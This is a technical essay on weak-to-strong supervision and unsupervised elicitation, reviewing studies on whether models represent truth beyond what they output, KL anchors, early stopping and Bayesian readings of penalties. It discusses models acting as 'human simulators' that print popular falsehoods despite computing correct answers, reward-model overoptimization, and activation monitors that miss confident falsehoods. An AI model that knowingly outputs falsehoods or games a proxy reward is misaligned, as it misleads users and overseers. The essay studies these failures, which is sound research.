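A human simulator is one case of a model sorting its answers by something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens with methods that draw answers out of a pretrained model using either no labels or only labels for a much easier task. They argue that earlier tests of these methods used unusually convenient data, in which truth was the most salient feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer.

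For the salience test, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair at random. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor had endorsed that solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. A professor's opinion is also reasonable to rely on in ordinary text, where professors are usually right about school maths.

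They also used data in which two features compete naturally. One set contains statements by politicians and other public figures, labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method mostly picked up political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, but nearly all of them still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Likewise, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels generally matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

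Two other tests removed the other conveniences. In one, most training examples were of one kind, as they would be for someone looking for rare malicious code. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands and made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences safe. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only one method exceeded 0.75.

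The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Their measure of this is

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. If the two sets of scores look the same, the result is 0.5. If they have the same mean but the maths scores have four times the variance, it is 0.8. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, yet none reached a relative confidence of 0.6. They were about as sure of political opinions as of arithmetic.

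Canavan and colleagues had two hopes for doing better. One was to combine an unsupervised method with labels from an easy task, so that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. The other was to build many predictors and combine them, in case at least one had found the truth. The results for individual methods are mixed:

| Method | How it finds answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompting | Uses the model's own labels as examples in the next prompt, several times over | The only method to follow sexual explicitness more than toxicity when asked to |
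| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Finds a direction in the activations that gives a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores | 0.75 AUROC on commands with balanced data (8B model); much worse on maths if every training solution was correct |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Finds the direction along which claims and their negations differ most | Also much worse on maths if every training solution was correct |
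| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on true and false statements about which number is larger | On commands, 0.87 AUROC with the 70B model and 0.67 with the 8B model |
| CCS plus easy labels | Trains on both objectives together | Followed political leaning when asked about facts |
| Ensembles of PCA probes | Combine the scores of 128 or 256 directions | The only methods to follow facts more than political leaning when asked to |

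The two hoped-for remedies helped in some tests, but no method was reliable across all of them. The repeated-prompting result matters most for ICM, because repeated prompting produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models or test weak-to-strong methods, so they don't show directly that an anchored student would fail. But if political leaning is more salient than accuracy in the pretrained model, keeping a student close to that model will also keep political leaning salient. People might not notice, because these methods are most useful where there are no correct labels to check against.

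### What a model says and what it represents

Defenders of the hidden-knowledge view reply that a model may represent the truth internally and still print the popular falsehood, because it predicts that the falsehood will come next. In that case, wrong answers on TruthfulQA don't show that the model lacks the right ones. The easy-to-hard probe in the table offers some support for this. It learned only from statements about numbers, yet it ranked safe commands above malicious ones 87% of the time in the larger model.

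Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, explain how next-word training might produce such a representation. Sources that are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others and to share a style, so a model can predict text better if it infers which kind of source the text comes from. Joshi and colleagues call such a group of sources a persona, and suggest that a model infers the persona from a question and answers truthfully or untruthfully to match.

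They tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. Before Alpaca began answering a TruthfulQA question, a linear probe on its activations could predict whether the answer would be true, with an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated score to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Since the training answers contained almost no information about the test questions, the fine-tuning must mostly have changed which answers the model selected.

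However, some of this could be a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

In a cleaner, artificial experiment, they trained a small model on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator in the equations had a true and a false meaning, and some agents almost always used the true ones. The model then gave true answers on behalf of a truthful agent even for an operator it had never seen that agent use. It no longer did so when no group of agents was truthful across all the operators. Probes on the model's last layer recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, whichever agent the model was answering for. Probes for an unrelated answer did much worse, so the model computed both answers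 and then output the one that fit the agent.

If large models work in a similar way, weak labels would teach a student which persona to adopt. Labels with a few random mistakes might still lead it to imitate a careful expert, but labels that contain common misconceptions would lead it to imitate an ordinary person who believes them. The student would then become a human simulator even though it had computed the right answers.

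*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers the related explanation that true statements tend to appear near other true statements. In Llama 3 8B, putting false sentences before a question lowered the probability of the correct answer. Shifting the model's activations along a "truth" direction generally raised it again, even with the false sentences still there. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model's internal distinction between true and false affects its output.

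Recent tests give conflicting results on whether a model's activations reveal its confident errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines the half of the questions on which each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, the models got 39% of these wrong. Probes were better than the models' own confidence at ranking true answers above false ones in every model, with a median advantage in AUROC of 0.18 or 0.30 depending on the type of probe. But in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a monitor that reads activations could barely detect confident falsehoods on the same benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.50 for one model and 0.57 for another. The results probably differ because the probes and the monitor detect different things. The monitor detects signs that a model is predicting text badly, and a model that repeats a popular myth may be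 predicting text very well.

A successful probe isn't conclusive either, because it may have learned something other than truth. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on several models' representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answer, rather than the true one, had the negations, hedging and extra length. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 27% of the time, far worse than guessing. It had scored 63% on naturally written answers, so the failure would have been easy to miss in a test that used only those. Training it on a version of TruthfulQA without most of the surface cues raised its accuracy on the new pairs to 45%.

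Probes fitted only on cases where the model answers truthfully have a similar problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that such a probe could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to print, since the two are the same in those cases. In a game where models also had to give false answers, the predictions of these probes followed the correct answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. This would be expected if a model first computes the correct answer and then selects what to print.

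It would be even more reassuring if models represented "people believe this" separately from "this is true". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. A probe that separates falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods is almost perpendicular to the truth probe. But the paper warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of truth. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that they may capture the model's own belief, which can be wrong, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they may capture the labels people gave them. The last possibility is the most troubling for weak supervision, because the labels people provide there may be wrong.

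### What an anchor on outputs preserves

Overall, the evidence favours a modest form of the reply, that models often represent more of the truth than they output, though not reliably on the questions people get wrong. But an anchor on outputs compares the student only with what the pretrained model would have output, so it gives no weight to truth that is present in the activations but missing from the answer.

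A KL penalty resists correcting a misconception far more than settling an open question. Suppose fine-tuning would raise the student's probability for the right answer to 0.9. If the pretrained model gave that answer 0.5, the penalty KL(student‖pretrained) is about 0.37. If it favored a myth and gave the right answer only 0.1, the penalty is about 1.76, nearly five times as much. The same large penalty protects answers that are right and that the pretrained model gave high probability, because it depends only on the model's confidence and not on whether the answer is correct. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning worked by moving Alpaca far from its original answers, which a strong output penalty would have resisted.

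One possible remedy is to anchor the student to the model's answers under a better prompt. With the same weights, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 12.5% of TruthfulQA's questions under a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, 20.4% under the standard prompt and 58.1% under a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. But the share of answers that were both true and informative was 10.9%, 18.2% and 21.4%, respectively. Under the prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 stopped repeating myths mostly by declining to answer, so a student anchored to those answers would have learned to decline more than to answer correctly.

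## The view that anchoring is ordinary regularization

On the third view, the pretrained model's beliefs hardly matter. Students tend to learn the general pattern in their labels before they learn the supervisor's particular mistakes, so any method that limits training by the right amount will leave many of the mistakes unlearned. The first two views both attribute an anchor's effect to the pretrained model's beliefs, though they disagree about whether those beliefs are true.

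For example, suppose each weak label is the sum of the right answer and a systematic error, and gradient descent learns each part at its own rate. By time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of a part with rate ψ. If ψ is 1 for the right answer and 0.01 for the error, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the right answer and 5% of the error. By t = 500 it has learned 99% of the error as well. This student started with no prior beliefs, so its early advantage can't have come from them.

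### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. On reward modelling, they tracked each student's accuracy on true labels while it trained on weak ones. If the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student, accuracy typically rose throughout. With larger gaps, it often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The student was getting better at predicting its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. It wasn't memorizing individual labels, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

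To measure how much performance was lost, the team found the point in each run when the student was most accurate on the true test labels. On reward modelling, stopping there raised PGR by around 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. These gains may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

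Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it needs the true labels that weak supervision is meant to do without. Held-out weak labels are a poor substitute, because a student's accuracy on them keeps rising as it learns their systematic errors. A small set of carefully checked answers would help where people can produce one. But with 400 such answers, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large fall in accuracy but not to locate its peak.

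Using an anchor instead leaves the same difficulty, because someone has to choose its strength. Burns and colleagues used true labels to tune their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets.

The confidence loss reduced overfitting. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR with plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. However, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Perfect stopping can do no better than the best point of a plain run, which was probably far short of 0.8. So preventing late overfitting seems to explain only part of the gain.

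### Beating a supervisor without pretraining

The strongest support for the regularization view comes from mathematical models in which a student with no prior knowledge outperforms its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student network, which is much wider than the supervisor, outperforms it if training stops early but copies it if training runs to the end.

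Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated the error of an infinitely wide student at every stopping time. The student learns each component of the supervisor's output by the same rule, 1 − exp(−ψt), where ψ is smaller for more complicated components. It can therefore learn components as complicated as the target while learning very little of the supervisor's more complicated errors.

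On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the student's error starts at 1 and ends at the supervisor's error, but it can fall far below the supervisor's error during training. It can't fall below the square of the supervisor's error, so if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01. When all of the target is equally complicated, stopping at a good time brings the student's error within a constant factor of this limit. When some parts are more complicated than others, they may need different stopping times, and the student can gain less. The student gains essentially nothing if the target is too complicated for the supervisor to represent. These results rest on an approximation that closely matches simulations.

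The lower limit also depends on the student starting from zero. A student that started at the right answer would have no error before training began. In this setting, a student error far below the square of the supervisor's error would therefore suggest prior knowledge.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar effect in a small network that learns its own features from a random start. Each example contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The supervisor is linear and can only guess when an example has only hard signals. But it can use the easy signal to correctly label examples that have both, and the student can learn from these what the hard signals mean. With plenty of data, the student reached almost zero test error while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. After continued training made the student fit all the labels,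 its test error rose to about the supervisor's level.

Other kinds of regularization besides early stopping can work without pretraining. Moniri and Hassani analysed ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the weights and so pulls them towards zero, an anchor that contains no information about the task. They prove that a ridge student can outperform its supervisor only if the supervisor's own penalty is below its best value, σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise in the true labels, d is the number of features and n is the number of examples the supervisor trained on.

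With plenty of data, this student scales down the supervisor's weights. Suppose the true weights have a squared length of 1, and the supervisor's weights are the true weights plus independent noise with a squared length of 0.5. Multiplying the supervisor's weights by two thirds reduces their expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.33. But this scaling doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so a yes-or-no classifier that goes by the sign would be no more accurate. Gains of this kind may therefore have little bearing on the classification tasks in most weak-to-strong experiments.

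A student doesn't need prior knowledge to beat its supervisor, but in language models prior knowledge seems to matter a great deal. Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer at every checkpoint, yet the earliest checkpoints failed. If training only a linear layer had been enough to produce the gains, it should have worked at those checkpoints too.

Early stopping may itself work by protecting what a model learned in pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which early stopping lets a student learn one task from weak labels without losing the features it had already learned for other tasks.

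### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two methods more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices between pairs of replies. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well with a proxy, and checked the language model's replies with the gold model. The proxy is much like a weak supervisor because it imperfectly copies the gold model's judgement.

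As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. It approximately followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, for instance, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and is back to its starting value at about 403. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

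Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of different strengths. At any given distance from the starting model, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Its only effect on the gold score was to make it level off earlier, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

This is good evidence that a KL penalty and early stopping can have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the starting model's beliefs are irrelevant. All the runs began from a pretrained model that had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and early stopping also keeps a model close to that starting point. Testing whether the beliefs matter would require comparing runs that start from models with different beliefs.

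### How easily the student can copy

Regularization can only help to the extent that the student would otherwise copy the supervisor's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students trained with plain fine-tuning often agreed with the supervisor at a noticeably higher rate than the supervisor was right, so they were copying some of its errors. On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't copy an error answers correctly. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the student's accuracy is 78.5%. If the student copied only 30% of the wrong answers and still agreed with 95% of the right ones, its accuracy would be 87.5%.

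Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially where the supervisors were wrong. This counts against the simplest version of the regularization view, in which a student avoids errors because it has limited capacity to fit them. If that were the reason, larger students would probably copy more errors, because they can fit more complicated patterns. The team suggests that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones when fine-tuning data is limited. Another possibility is that the right answer is more salient in larger models.

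Either explanation could account for the poor results of standard regularizers. Stronger weight decay and dropout, low-rank updates, fitting a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network, and a moving average of the weights all failed to improve results significantly. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at imitating the supervisor but didn't improve their final accuracy. The team didn't fully tune these methods, and cautions that regularization could matter more when a student can fit the weak labels well.

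Large networks may also need less protection from random errors than the usual justification for early stopping suggests. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image classifiers on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the car labels. Larger, deeper networks hardly got worse, and they performed best after memorizing all the car labels. If weak-to-strong students get worse late in training, it is probably because they learn patterns in the weak labels' errors. This fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose students improved steadily when the errors were random flips.

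Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question. The sentence gave the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 (with an uncertainty of 0.108) with the confidence loss, although several tasks still showed real gains. The student had the same pretrained knowledge as before, so that knowledge alone doesn't prevent copying.

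Early stopping would probably not have helped here either. A student can learn to repeat an answer in the prompt faster than it can learn the task, which reverses the rates in the example at the start. An anchor to the model's predictions for the original questions might do better, because those predictions can't depend on the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues didn't test one. The case matters because human errors may be almost as easy to copy for a model pretrained on human writing.

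A tight anchor could even make simple errors worse. In the tests of direct alignment methods, smaller models and models held to a smaller KL divergence relied more on simple features such as length. If a supervisor's mistakes depend on the length of a question, a student that can change only a little may learn the mistakes before the task.

### Stronger regularization on an open model

EleutherAI tested several other ways of keeping a student from fitting its labels too closely. Their Llama 3 8B student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but none of the changes consistently increased the gain:

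| Change | Reason for trying it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the training data with the student, train a fresh copy, and repeat once | Each new copy should stay closer to what is salient in the pretrained model | No consistent improvement |
| Add the confidence loss | It lets the student disagree with the supervisor | Better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not significant (p = 0.135) |
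| Penalize uncertain predictions, or train only on examples where the student is unsure | Variants of the same idea | Not convincingly better |
| Use simple probes on the student's activations to predict answers, relabel the data or remove suspect labels | The probes should favour salient features | Poor on many datasets, occasionally better than the student |

One of the probes predicts an answer from the labels of the k training examples with the most similar activations. A larger k averages over more examples and so regularizes more strongly. On most datasets, accuracy fell steadily as k rose above 50.

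These results are evidence against the idea that more regularization is generally better, but the ordinary student was already quite regularized. EleutherAI trained it with rank-8 LoRA, used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, and used the confidence loss by default in experiments that weren't comparing losses. There may have been little overfitting left to prevent. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the model's knowledge about these tasks, and warns that larger models could behave differently. EleutherAI estimates that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect from the confidence loss at this scale.

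### Testing an anchor with the wrong beliefs

If anchoring is ordinary regularization, an inaccurate anchor should help as much as an accurate one of the same strength. A researcher could test this by shuffling the pretrained model's predictions among the questions. The shuffled predictions would be exactly as confident as the originals but carry no information about the questions they were attached to.

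In the earlier blending example, an even mix of the weak label (0.3) and the model's own prediction (0.9) gave "correct" a target of 0.6. Shuffled predictions with an average of 0.5 would instead give a target of 0.4 on average, which still favours the supervisor's answer. They could make the student less confident or slow its learning of the errors, but on average they couldn't correct a label. The three views therefore make different predictions:

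| View | Effect of shuffled predictions | Effect of real predictions where people are commonly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model already knows the answer | Little or no gain | Gain |
| The model repeats what people say | Little or no gain | Loss |
| Anchoring is ordinary regularization | Same gain as real predictions | Same gain as shuffled predictions |

Regularization could explain only part of the benefit. If anchoring to the model's real predictions added 20 points of PGR and anchoring to shuffled ones added 15, regularization could account for three quarters of the gain.

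The existing evidence is less direct, but it suggests that the accuracy of the model's pretrained beliefs matters. The method Wen and colleagues describe stopped working when the task changed to checking code, where the model's zero-shot predictions were much weaker. If anchoring were only regularization, weaker predictions should not have made a difference, although the new task also changed the supervisor's errors and how easily the student could learn them.

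## Does a KL penalty weigh labels against prior beliefs as Bayes' rule would?

A student should rely more on its pretrained prior where that prior is more reliable. Bayes' rule gives the ideal balance. It multiplies the prior probability of each answer by its likelihood, which here means the probability that the supervisor would give this label if that answer were right, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty essentially performs this update, with the pretrained model as the prior.

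One form of the KL penalty weighs labels against prior beliefs as Bayes' rule would. But with weak labels, the result is good only if the penalty's strength is well chosen and the assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes are accurate.

### Three objectives and where they lead

Let p₀(y), w(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the pretrained model, the weak label and the student assign to answer y. Assume the student can learn any q and trains until it reaches the best one.

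Adding β × KL(p₀‖q) to the cross-entropy loss amounts to training on blended labels, because the parts of the total that depend on q are

−Σ w(y) log q(y) − β Σ p₀(y) log q(y) = −Σ [w(y) + βp₀(y)] log q(y)

This is a cross-entropy loss with w + βp₀ as its target, so the best student matches that target after rescaling:

q = (w + βp₀) / (1 + β)

The result is an ordinary weighted average. Speech researchers have long used it to adapt a recognizer to one person's voice from a small amount of speech, as in *Speaker Adaptation for Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019).

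If the trainer instead minimizes KL(q‖w) + β × KL(q‖p₀), with the student first in both terms, the total is

(1 + β) Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) log [w(y) p₀(y)^β]

and the best student is a weighted geometric mean:

q ∝ (w p₀^β)^(1/(1 + β))

A geometric mean is zero if either of its parts is zero, so a hard label would override the prior completely, whatever the value of β.

In RLHF, the student maximizes a reward r(y) minus β × KL(q‖p₀). To find the best student, define

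q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(q‖q*). The first term doesn't depend on q and the second is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the best student. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for any β.

Korbak and colleagues are referring to this last objective. Without the penalty, the best student would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, exp(r/β) multiplies the prior as a likelihood does in Bayes' rule. If r is the log-likelihood of the weak label and β is 1, the update is identical to Bayes' rule.

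### One disputed question

Suppose the pretrained model gives "true" a probability of 0.8, and a supervisor who is right 70% of the time says "false". The supervisor would say this with probability 0.3 if the answer were "true" and 0.7 if it were "false". Bayes' rule gives "true" a probability of

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

So the student should still answer "true", but with less confidence. The table shows what each objective gives, using a soft label of 0.3 for "true" in the two averages and the log-likelihood as the reward:

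| β | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 (Bayes' rule) |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The choice of β determines whether the label overrides the model's prior belief. In the last column, it does whenever β is below about 0.61. Choosing β amounts to assuming how accurate the supervisor is. Setting β = 2 assumes this supervisor is right 60% of the time, and β = 0.5 assumes 84%.

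When β is 1, all three objectives favour the more confident source's answer, but they differ in how confident they make the student. If the supervisor had agreed that the answer was "true", both averages would give about 0.75, while Bayes' rule would give 0.90, because two independent sources that agree are better evidence than either alone.

The ordinary average also limits how much a near-certain belief can count. Suppose the pretrained model gives "true" a probability of 0.999, the label gives it 0.1 and β is 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.40, which favors "false". The geometric mean is 0.70 and the reward-based objective gives 0.93, so both still favor "true". Keeping the pretrained belief helps if the model's near-certainty is justified, but hurts if it comes from a popular myth.

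Fine-tuning experiments often add β × KL(q‖p₀) to ordinary cross-entropy. This combined loss has no equally simple solution, but with β = 1 it also gives about 0.57 on the disputed question.

### Where the Bayesian reading breaks down

One can read any reward as the log-likelihood for some imaginary supervisor, so the result is always Bayesian in a sense, but the imaginary supervisor may not resemble the real one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view currently offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

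No single β is right if the supervisor's accuracy varies. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the student gives an answer a prior probability of 0.8 and the supervisor's label contradicts it, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.31 on an easy question and leaves it at 0.8 on a hard one. A student that assumes 70% accuracy throughout arrives at 0.63 in both cases, so on easy questions it keeps an answer that is probably wrong. A plain KL penalty can't learn how the supervisor's errors vary, though some methods try to.

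*Conditional Teacher-Student Learning* (2019), which also adapts speech models, varies the balance between the label and the original model's prediction from one example to the next. The adapted model learns only from the original model when that model's prediction matches the label, and only from the label when it doesn't. This makes sense when the labels are reliable, but with weak labels the adapted model would be trained towards the supervisor's answer every time the supervisor and the original model disagreed.

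Systematic errors cause more trouble, because the usual calculation treats each label as independent evidence. Suppose the supervisor answers ten versions of the disputed question and says "false" every time. Multiplying the ten likelihoods cuts the probability of "true" from 0.8 to less than 0.001. But if the same misconception produced all ten answers, they provide no more evidence than one answer, and the probability should still be 0.63.

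A more careful Bayesian could ask what process produced the labels, but this can make things worse. EleutherAI suggests treating weak labels as stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, while the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, its labels could be the truth with random mistakes, or they could follow a learnable rule that reproduces its answers exactly. Each label favours the second hypothesis by a factor of about 1.8 on average, so even if the student's prior favoured the truth by a million to one, about 23 labels would cancel it.

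Bayes' rule correctly favors the second hypothesis here, because it describes the labels better. But the developer wants the truth, not the best description of the labels. A student that reasoned perfectly about where its labels came from could very quickly become a human simulator, unless it also understood that the labels were only evidence about the truth.

A KL penalty on each example keeps the same weight relative to the labels however many there are, because the total penalty grows with the data. Suppose the pretrained model assigns "true" a probability of 0.5 on a group of similar questions, and 90% of the weak labels say "true". With the ordinary average and β = 1, the student settles at 0.7 whether it sees 100 labels or a million. A conventional prior worth 100 labels would also give 0.7 after 100 labels, but 0.90 after 10,000.

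A prior over the model's weights also loses influence as labels accumulate, because it enters the calculation once while every label adds another term. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) covers training with such a prior, called maximum a posteriori adaptation, alongside KL penalties on outputs. But in practice, trainers often average the loss over examples and keep the penalty on the weights fixed. The penalty then doesn't lose influence either, unless they reduce it as the dataset grows.

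A KL penalty follows Bayes' rule less closely than it appears to, but this may be an advantage when the labels are weak. If the penalty is permanent, repeating systematic errors can't move the student past a fixed point between its prior and its labels. However, the penalty also keeps the student from ever fully learning good labels.

That fixed point is still a compromise between two flawed sources. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, analyse a linear student that fits weak labels while a penalty of strength η pulls it towards the pretrained model. They prove that its expected squared error is at least

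[b_w² + η²b₀² + η(1 − a)(1 − c)] / (1 + η)²

where b_w² and b₀² are the squared biases of the supervisor and the pretrained model, a is the weight the pretrained model already gives to the wanted concept, and c measures how closely the supervisor follows that concept. The last term is never negative. If the two squared biases are 0.4 and 0.6, the other terms alone keep the error at 0.24 or above for every η, however many labels there are. The student may do better than both of its sources, but it can't reach the truth by averaging them.

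A large enough reward can also overcome the penalty. Moving all of the student's probability to behaviour that the pretrained model gives a probability of 0.001 produces a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the shift is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than 6.9β. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this makes a Bayesian imitator of trusted people a less robust anchor than the people themselves, because the imitator must give some probability to strange behaviour that it has too little evidence to rule out. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that withholds probability from any action it isn't sure the trusted people would take. However, it may withhold so much that no policy stays close to it.

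### Using the labels to infer the task

Somerstep and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the question of which task the weak labels are meant to teach, rather than which answer is right. They prompt the strong model with some weakly labelled examples and have it answer the remaining training questions. They then fine-tune the model on its answers instead of the weak labels for those questions.

In their mathematical model, the strong model's output is a mixture of concepts, and the examples in the prompt shift weight towards the concept that fits them best. The probability of settling on the wrong concept falls exponentially as the number of examples grows, even if the supervisor is biased. Once the model settles on the right concept, its answers no longer contain the supervisor's errors.

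This depends on two strong assumptions, that the strong model already has the right concept and that the supervisor's errors don't point towards any of the model's other concepts. The second assumption excludes the case where one of those other concepts is a human simulator.

The team tested the method by having weak models teach GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo to talk like a pirate. The weak models had the right style but often got the facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in character that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with other pirate replies in its prompt, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

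They also tried something close to a KL penalty. They couldn't change the loss function for OpenAI's models, so they included each training question twice, once with the weak answer and once with the strong model's own. On average, this is the same as cross-entropy plus KL(p₀‖q) with β = 1, using samples of the pretrained model's answers instead of its probabilities. GPT-4o graded the resulting GPT-4o-mini students from 1 to 10 on a 100-question version of TruthfulQA. Averaged over four weak supervisors, the scores were:

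| Training answers | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Weak answers and the strong model's own | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| The strong model's answers after seeing weak examples | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The penalty preserved most of the anchored students' accuracy, but they also learned much less of the style. The formula for the average predicts this, because the original model supplied half of the answers and hardly ever talks like a pirate. But pirate talk is an unusually easy test for the other method, because a model can infer the style without accepting any of the facts. On maths problems, that method improved GPT-3.5-Turbo, which plain fine-tuning on weak answers often made worse, but it helped GPT-4o-mini only a little.

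### Reversing the divergence from the weak labels

Cross-entropy training minimizes KL(w‖q), apart from a constant. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes minimizing KL(q‖w) instead. Neither objective includes the pretrained prior, unlike the similar-looking penalties above. If the student can match the labels exactly and trains for long enough, both objectives make it a perfect copy of the supervisor.

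The difference is in how the student gets there. Suppose it gives "true" 0.95 and the weak label gives it 0.4. Cross-entropy pushes down the student's score for "true" (its log odds) with a force of 0.55, the gap between the two probabilities. For the reversed divergence the force is

q(1 − q) × [log odds of q − log odds of w]

which is about 0.16. If the student were at 0.5, both forces would be about 0.1. So the reversed loss pushes much less against beliefs the student already holds confidently, and if training is short this should preserve more of the pretrained prior.

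Reversing the divergence also comes with a guarantee for a student that trains only a final linear layer on sufficiently good pretrained features:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

Here the disagreement is KL(student‖supervisor), and the errors are KL divergences from the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) gives a related result that also puts the student first in the divergence, for a student that is a weighted combination of several simpler predictors.

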